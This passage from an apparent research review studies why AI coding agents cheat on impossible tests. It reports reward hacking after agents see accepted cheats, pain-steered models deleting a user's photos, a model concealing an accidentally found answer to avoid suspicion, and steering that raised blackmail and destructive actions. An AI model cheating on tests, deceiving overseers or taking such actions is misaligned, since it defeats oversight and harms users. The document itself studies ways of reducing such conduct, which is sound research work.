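The agent-swarm experiments in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* are a problem for any explanation that depends on mounting frustration, because the agents did not need a longer history of failure to start cheating. Each agent had a programming problem with one faulty test, which no correct solution could pass. Of the agents that could see a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

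Much of the difference seems to come from permission. When told that code passing the visible tests is accepted, 30 of 68 agents working alone cheated, compared with 4 of 68 agents shown an empty record without that statement. Copying fell from 96% to 68% when the record included a notice that an audit had reversed the acceptance of the cheat. Agents often cited the acceptance in their reasoning, which fits both learned incentive and rationalization.

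The teammate's code also showed agents how to cheat. Showing agents a working cheat with no author or label raised cheating from 4 of 60 to 12 of 60. Even after an AI reviewer had rejected nearly every cheat, 59 of the 172 agents that saw a cheat went on to cheat.

Among agents shown a record of six teammates failing with honest code, 14% cheated, compared with none of those shown an empty record. The agents that saw these failures could learn that honest code fails, as the progress-signal explanation requires, without having failed repeatedly themselves.

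Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Permission and a ready method therefore do not make every model cheat, and differences in training are a likely reason.

### Harm with nothing to gain

*The Pain Axis* (Tagliabue, Dung and Berg, 2026) raises the opposite difficulty, because an altered state increased misconduct that served no purpose. The researchers built a direction from sentences about physical and emotional pain and used it to steer Qwen 2.5 models while the models chose between two buttons. They had first trained the models not to deny having feelings, because the larger ones otherwise seldom engaged with the task.

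With the pain direction added, the two larger models chose a harmful button in 25–71% of trials when relief was promised and in 51–75% when nothing was promised, compared with 0–5% without steering. The 32-billion-parameter model chose to delete photos of the user's children rather than the user's spam folder 94% of the time. It also often chose to delete its own weights. Fear steering had no such effect in that model, and pain steering did not change its accuracy on factual questions.

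None of the five explanations predicts this well. The models had no failing task, nothing to gain and no need for an excuse. They were not seeking relief either. The steered 32-billion-parameter model could press a relief button with no penalty or a button that did nothing, and it chose relief 56% of the time, compared with 86% without steering. A person in pain would probably choose relief more often, so this result also counts against simple imitation.

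Tagliabue and colleagues suggest that the steering weakened the models' regard for consequences. If ordinary frustration had a similar effect, it could increase cheating by weakening a learned restraint, without giving the agent a new motive. This would suggest a general rise in misconduct, which Gemma's rejections did not produce.

There are good reasons not to extend the result to ordinary runs. Without steering, the model never chose the harmful button in conversations that raised its pain reading. Halving the steering strength removed most of the effect, and increasing it by half made the model's choices depend on the buttons' positions. The steered model also often named the harmful button both when asked which was better and when asked which was worse, so its choices may not reflect a preference.

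The "pain" direction may also be misnamed. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) found that pain steering made a model write words such as "ashamed" and "worthless", but none of the 160 completions contained words for physical pain.

### Combining the explanations

Learned incentive may determine how ready a model is to cheat, while a frustration-like state affects when it does so. A simple way to write this is

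$$\log \frac{p}{1-p} = T + S$$

where $p$ is the chance of cheating at a given moment, $T$ is the readiness that training has produced for that situation, and $S$ is the contribution of the state. If $T = -6$, raising $S$ from 0 to 2 increases the chance of cheating from 0.2% to 1.8%. If $T = -1$, the same rise takes it from 27% to 73%. The same state could therefore make a large difference in Qwen and almost none in a model such as Opus 5.5.

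The other explanations are compatible with this account. A progress signal could supply the state, human text could have first linked it to cheating, and reinforcement learning could strengthen that link. A convenient excuse or an accepted cheat could raise $T$ for a particular task. The disagreement is over whether $S$ has any effect when the agent's estimate of its chances of success is held fixed, and where any such effect comes from.

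To distinguish between the explanations, researchers could train three copies of one open model on the same tasks. A loophole would earn reward only after several failures in copy A, only on the first attempt in copy B, and never in copy C. Researchers would then restart all three from identical histories on impossible tasks and raise or lower the frustration-like state by amounts that occur naturally, using random directions as controls. They would also ask separate copies of each run to estimate the chance that honest work would pass.

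Some runs would offer an approved hint. Others would offer a useless command that lowered the reading. Still others would include a clear statement that the shortcut breaks the rules, but the check would still accept the shortcut.

| Explanation | Result that would support it |
|---|---|
| Learned incentive | A and B cheat more than C, but changing the state has no effect when the estimated chance of success stays the same |
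| Imitation | Raising the state increases cheating about equally in all three copies and in the original model |
| Signal to change strategy | Raising the state makes agents take the hint when there is one and cheat mainly when there is not |
| Relief | Raising the state increases cheating mainly in A, and agents also run the useless command |
| Rationalization | The clear statement removes most of the cheating, whatever the level of the state |

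If raising the state increased cheating mainly in A but agents ignored the useless command, the state would be a learned cue rather than something the agent was trying to escape. A simpler first step would be to steer Olmo 3's published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning. Imitation would be the more likely explanation if steering affected cheating equally at both stages, while a link learned from reward would be more likely if the effect appeared only after reinforcement learning.

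## Changing the state to change the behaviour

If a frustration-like state makes agents cheat or give up, changing that state might make them behave better. A successful method should reduce misconduct, leave the agent able to notice its own errors, and change the state itself rather than only the words that express it. A fall in cheating alone is weak evidence of success, because an agent that cannot notice its failures has no reason to cheat. Qwen stopped noticing its failures under the strongest steering.

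Some of the largest falls in cheating have come from changing the task and leaving the model alone.

### Clearer instructions and a way out

Zhong and colleagues compared four sets of instructions on the conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks in ImpossibleBench. All four banned changes to the tests. The loosest also told the agent to pass every test, and another omitted only that demand. A stricter set asked the agent to look for flawed tests and to prioritize writing a correct program over passing the tests. The strictest told it not to tailor the code to the tests, and to stop and explain the flaw if it found a flawed test.

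On the SWE-bench tasks, they also let agents submit a phrase that flagged the task for a human and ended the run.

| Change | Tasks | Model | Cheating before | Cheating after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strictest instructions | LiveCodeBench | GPT-5 | 92% | 1% |
| Strictest instructions | LiveCodeBench | o3 | over 85% | 33% |
| Strict instructions | SWE-bench | GPT-5 | 66% | 54% |
| Strict instructions | SWE-bench | Claude Opus 4.1 | 55% | 50% |
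| Option to stop and report | SWE-bench | GPT-5 | 54% | 9% |
| Option to stop and report | SWE-bench | o3 | 49% | 12% |

Dropping the demand to pass every test made little difference by itself. GPT-5 and o3 still cheated on more than 85% of the LiveCodeBench tasks. The explicit guidance about flawed tests reduced cheating much more. The instructions had no significant effect on how many of the original, sound problems the models solved.

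Under strict SWE-bench instructions that already discouraged cheating, GPT-5 cheated on 54% of the tasks, but the rate fell when it was also given a way to end the run. Without that option, an agent that objected to a test kept receiving rejections. Ending the run early also removes later chances to cheat, but this probably explains only a small part of the drop, because allowing one submission instead of several lowered the average cheating rate across models by only 5 percentage points. The option reduced cheating much less in Claude Opus 4.1.

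An agent has to notice the contradiction to report it, so this method rewards attention to errors. Agents could use this option to give up on tasks that are merely hard, but Zhong and colleagues found only a small loss of performance on the original tasks. Hiding the tests cut cheating almost to zero but also made agents solve fewer of the original tasks. Making the tests read-only stopped agents from editing them and preserved honest performance, though agents could still write special cases for them.

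Zhong and colleagues did not measure the models' states, so their result is not evidence that changing the state changes behaviour. An approved exit might make an agent less frustrated, or the agent might simply infer from it that the user prefers an honest report to a pass. A developer who only wants less cheating doesn't need to know which explanation is right.

### Presenting failure differently

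Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues suggest changing how failures are presented to an agent, but they did not test this. The nearest evidence comes from Soligo and colleagues, who told Gemma 3 27B in its prompt that it was naturally calm and did not take criticism personally, and added encouragement to each rejection. Its average frustration score in three-turn conversations fell from 4.3 to 2. But 10.5% of its replies still scored 5 or more, a higher share than for any model outside the Gemma and Gemini families without such reassurance.

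Some of the encouragement also changed what counted as success. One message told Gemma that finding a solution and proving the puzzle impossible were both "wins", which gave it an acceptable outcome other than solving the puzzle. That change may have done as much as the soothing tone to make Gemma sound less frustrated.

Jhaveri and colleagues showed Gemma examples of calm replies to 32 complaints about failure. This produced negative emotion instead of calm, possibly because the examples also filled the conversation with complaints.

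A proper test on coding agents would hold the information constant. After each failed submission, every agent would see a list of the tests that had failed. Some would also see a running count of their failed submissions, which the others could work out from their own history. Researchers would compare how often the two groups cheated and ask each agent which tests were still failing. If the count increased cheating, the way feedback presents failure would matter apart from the facts it contains.

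### Preference training

Soligo and colleagues used the reassured replies as training data. They kept those that scored 0 or 1 for frustration on every turn and deleted the reassurance, so that the model would learn to respond calmly without it. They then paired 280 of Gemma's more frustrated replies with calm replies to the same puzzles.

They trained Gemma on these pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes one reply in each pair more likely relative to the other. For a prompt $x$, a calm reply $y_c$ and a frustrated reply $y_f$, training reduces

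$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_c \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_f \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_f \mid x)}\right]\right)$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the probability that the model in training gives a reply, $\pi_0$ is the probability that the original model gives it, $\beta$ sets how strongly the method weighs departures from the original, and $\sigma$ converts the result to a number between 0 and 1. The formula contains nothing about emotion or accuracy, so the model learns whatever distinguishes the two sets of replies.

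The calm replies were not always good. In one puzzle, Gemma had to make 156 from 4, 6, 25 and 100. In its calm reply, it reviewed an earlier attempt that multiplied 4 by 2. It found an addition mistake but did not mention that 2 was not one of the given numbers.

After this training, the share of high-frustration replies fell from 35% to 0.3%. Every training pair concerned a number puzzle, but frustration also fell on factual questions and everyday requests. Gemma's scores on tests of mathematics, science and reasoning did not drop. Fine-tuning on 650 calm replies, with no frustrated ones for contrast, did not reduce frustration.

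The trained model still had trouble recovering once a reply had gone wrong. When it had to continue from near the end of extremely frustrated replies, 38% of its continuations scored 5 or more, which was better than the original Gemma but about the same as the base model.

Soligo and colleagues also checked whether the training had only hidden the frustration, by measuring how strongly activations in Gemma's middle layers favoured about 1,200 emotion words. When the original model processed a frustrated conversation, its anger score averaged 0.6 standard deviations above normal by the end of the first turn. On the same text, the trained model's scores for anger and sadness never exceeded 0.2. Training only the last 20 layers did not work well, while training layers 30 to 35 alone was nearly as effective as training every layer, which suggests that the training changed more than the final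 wording.

These results suggest that the training changed the model's state as well as its tone. But the measure depends on emotion words, which the model had been trained to avoid, so some other part of the state could have survived. Soligo and colleagues also did not test whether the trained model would cheat if given the chance, or whether it still noticed its own errors after rejection. Their method is the best demonstration that developers can remove expressed frustration, but its effect on misconduct is still unknown.

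### Fine-tuning on identical histories

Jhaveri and colleagues measured misconduct in five versions of Gemma 3 27B that they had trained. Each version continued the same conversations, which the original model had produced, so no version could behave better merely because its own earlier replies had been calmer.

Three versions of Gemma were trained on 6,000 of its own correct solutions to school mathematics problems, narrated in a calm or neutral tone. Two of these were also trained on 1,500 examples in which the model found and fixed a planted error. A fourth version was given character training to make its personality joyful. The fifth was trained on 15,172 invented documents about a fictional research field, which described failed attempts as a normal early part of long projects.

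After seven rejections, every version misbehaved less often than the original, by 12 to 39 percentage points. Their frustration and desperation readings were also lower, and their replies sounded less frustrated. The table compares misconduct after seven rejections with misconduct after seven neutral replies. The rates after neutral replies are calculated from the reported differences, assuming the original model's rate was 49.2%, as in the main experiment. The last column shows the change in how often the model corrected a wrong step in a mathematics solution.

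| Training | After rejections | After neutral replies | Gap (points) | Change in repairs (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.7% | 49.2% | 15.5 | |
| Calm solutions with error review | 46.2% | 34.5% | 11.7 | +3.3 to +5.5 |
| Neutral solutions with error review | 48.4% | 30.9% | 17.5 | about 0 |
| Calm solutions, no error review | 53.0% | 34.9% | 18.1 | −2.0 to −3.2 |
| Joyful character | 35.5% | 32.5% | 3.0 | −5.2 |
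| Documents reframing failure | 25.6% | 28.8% | −3.2 | −22.7 |

Every version of the training reduced misconduct after neutral replies, by 14 to 20 points from about 49%, so training did not work only by weakening the response to rejection. With neutral solutions and error review, misconduct fell slightly more after neutral replies than after rejections, so the gap between them did not shrink. With the joyful character and the documents, the drop after neutral replies was still more than half as large as the drop after rejections.

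Training on thousands of finished solutions may have caused this general improvement by making Gemma more inclined to keep working on a problem, or less inclined to use tools such as the one that opened the answer key. Lower frustration could still have contributed, because the impossible puzzles made the original Gemma sound fairly frustrated even without rejection. Tone seems to have mattered little, since training on neutral solutions reduced misconduct about as much as training on calm ones.

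Only the joyful version and the version trained on documents clearly reduced the extra misconduct that followed rejection, by 12.5 and 18.7 points respectively. Both also became worse at correcting errors. The joyful version caught 24.5% of planted errors, compared with 40.5% for the original. The version trained on documents repaired far fewer wrong steps and flagged 21% of correct solutions for fixing, up from 10%. It had become worse at telling right steps from wrong ones. Simple complacency would have reduced both the repairs and the false flags.

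The frustration reading fell by 1.07 standard deviations with the documents, 0.66 with the joyful character and 0.31 to 0.42 with the narrated solutions. The methods ranked in nearly the same order by how much they reduced misconduct, which offers some support for targeting the state. But training that changes one thing a lot usually changes others too, so the stronger methods could have reduced misconduct by impairing the model's judgement.

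Calm solutions alone slightly reduced repairs, while calm solutions with error-review examples increased them. Adding the same examples to character training might preserve its effect on rejection without the harm to error correction, but Jhaveri and colleagues did not try this combination. They also trained the joyful and document versions only once each, and decided to compare rejection with neutral replies after seeing the data, so both the benefit and the harm need to be replicated.

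### Steering during use

Steering at a moderate dose met all three standards on one task. It acted directly on task badness, and Qwen cheated much less while still pointing out the contradictory tests. But the margin for error is small. At a dose 50% larger, Qwen mentioned the contradiction only a little over half as often. A developer would have to find a safe dose for each model by testing it on tasks the agent keeps failing.

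Steering also assumes that the direction represents the cause of the behaviour. *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* (Peiris, 2026) argues that it may not. On this view, a model represents features of its situation, such as how few options remain, whether anyone is watching and whether an action can be undone. Emotion directions capture part of this representation because people describe situations in emotional language. Steering towards calm might then make the model's writing calmer while the model still represents itself as running out of options and acts accordingly.

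Peiris's account can explain some odd results in Claude Mythos Preview. Steering towards "paranoid" and towards "perfectionist" had similar effects on destructive actions, although one is an emotion and the other a trait. Both could make the model represent its situation as calling for care. The account can also explain why hopeful and satisfied readings accompanied an incorrect proof, if those readings tracked the model's progress towards a finished answer rather than whether the answer was correct.

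Anthropic reported that steering Sonnet 4.5 towards desperation increased cheating and sometimes left its tone unchanged. Steering towards calm reduced cheating. Peiris claims almost the reverse, that steering towards desperation changed the model's tone but not its behaviour. Anthropic's results do not refute Peiris's broader argument, because steering along a direction can alter behaviour even if that direction is not the representation that normally drives it.

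Peiris proposes a test using episodes in which Mythos Preview concealed what it had done. In one, the model accidentally found the answer to its task through an overly broad search. It submitted that answer and widened the confidence interval to avoid suspicion, aiming for "tight but not implausibly tight". Anthropic found internal patterns for strategic manipulation and avoiding suspicion, but did not report emotion readings for the episode. If the emotion readings stayed flat, methods that target emotions would probably miss this kind of misconduct.

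Peiris's account also suggests intervening on the situation itself. The option to stop and report does this by giving a stuck agent a legitimate way to finish. Measuring task badness before and after an agent learns about it would show whether the option also reduces that state without any steering.

### Composure in pretraining data

In its April 2026 study of Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic proposed intervening much earlier, during pretraining. Models seem to inherit their emotion representations largely from this stage, so Anthropic suggested choosing text that includes healthy ways of handling emotion, such as resilience under pressure, composed empathy, and warmth with appropriate boundaries. It left this for future work, and no direct test appears to have been published.

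The closest experiment is the document training by Jhaveri and colleagues, which also used text to teach a different attitude to failure. They trained a finished model, so their results are only a rough guide to what would happen in pretraining. The document training reduced misconduct the most, but it also did by far the most harm to error correction. A pretraining experiment should therefore check whether stories of people coping well with failure also show them finding out what went wrong.

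It is also unclear how much pretraining determines the behaviour. Gemma's unusual distress comes largely from later training. Jhaveri and colleagues cite work by Berg and Kaiser on OLMo models, in which the directions for positive and negative states barely changed after pretraining. In the 32-billion-parameter model, however, these states had almost no influence on choices until preference training. Pretraining may create the representations while later training determines how they affect behaviour.

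A test would need two models with the same later training, one pretrained on ordinary text and the other on text with added examples of composure. Researchers would have to measure misconduct as well as tone. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (2026) includes a useful scale for tone, which rates whether a fine-tuned model facing a hostile user collapses into distress or snaps at the user. The scale deliberately excludes the correctness of the work, so a model that cheated while staying polite would still score as composed.

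### What developers should aim for

The simplest approach is to make the model calmer. Anthropic suggests strengthening representations of calm, or teaching models not to associate failed software tests with desperation. The main objection is that calm can make an agent bolder. Steering Sonnet 4.5 away from nervousness increased blackmail, and steering Mythos Preview towards peaceful emotions increased destructive actions. Breaking only the link between failed tests and desperation avoids some of this risk because it leaves the model's caution elsewhere unchanged, but nobody has yet shown that training can be that precise.

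Jhaveri and colleagues propose keeping the state within a benign range. They expect agents to cheat and give up when functional welfare is low, and to flatter and comply excessively when it is high. They oppose removing the state because it may help an agent decide when to persist or change approach, and because it helps people predict what the agent will do. They also recommend testing models after histories of success and failure, since a test that starts with a fresh conversation covers only one state.

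The difficulty is finding the range. Suppose that making an agent calmer lowers its rate of cheating from 10% to 5% and raises its rate of destructive actions from 2% to 4%. If both kinds of misconduct are equally costly, the change helps, because the total falls from 12% to 9%. If a destructive action costs five times as much as a cheat, the expected cost rises:

$$0.10 + 5 \times 0.02 = 0.20 \quad\text{before}, \qquad 0.05 + 5 \times 0.04 = 0.25 \quad\text{after}$$

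The best state would depend on the agent's job. An agent that can delete a live database might need more caution than one that writes code in an isolated workspace. There may be no single best range of negative emotion, because different negative emotions can have opposite effects on the same behaviour, as desperation and nervousness did on blackmail.

Anthropic also argues that developers should let models express these states, because training a model to suppress them might leave the underlying representations in place and teach it to hide them, a habit that could spread. Soligo and colleagues share this concern, but in their experiment the internal measure fell along with the model's expressions of these states, so concealment is not inevitable.

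Leaving the expression alone also has a drawback, because frustrated text stays in the conversation and can influence what the model writes next. None of the models that Soligo and colleagues tested consistently recovered from a highly frustrated passage. The words can also be a poor warning sign, since the judge's frustration score did not predict misconduct in Gemma 3. A compromise would be to leave expressed emotion out of the training signal and improve the conditions that produce it. Frustrated outbursts became rarer during Claude Opus 4.8's training even though Anthropic had not penalised them.

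The remaining option is to fix the incentives instead of changing the frustration-like state. The Mythos Preview card supports this for some misconduct, which Anthropic traced to training examples that had rewarded closely related actions. Removing such examples, repairing faulty tests and giving agents an approved way to stop would make sense whether or not frustration plays a part.

Developers cannot fix every task an agent will meet after release, and incentives do not explain why steering changed Qwen's cheating when the task stayed the same. Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues, like Anthropic, suggest training models not to associate failed attempts with negative emotions. An existing technique, inoculation prompting, instead tells a model during training that cheating is acceptable. Jhaveri and colleagues cite an experiment in which this stopped cheating from spreading to sabotage and other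 misconduct, although the model still learned to cheat. Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues speculate that the technique may work by separating cheating from the pressure state.

They also suggest a "pressure valve", in which the developer writes a cheat into the agent's transcript so that the agent can carry on without needing to cheat itself. This may not work, because in experiments on the spread of cheating, agents that had seen a cheat accepted earlier in a conversation were much more likely to cheat on the next problem.

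Developers can also use emotion readings to fix incentives without training on the readings themselves. Anthropic sometimes used signs of negative emotion to find poorly framed tasks in Mythos Preview's training, then corrected the tasks. This works if frustration appears where a task is faulty, whether or not it affects what the model does. It may be less useful for newer models, since broken or impossible tasks caused very little of the distress that Claude Mythos 5.1 expressed in training.
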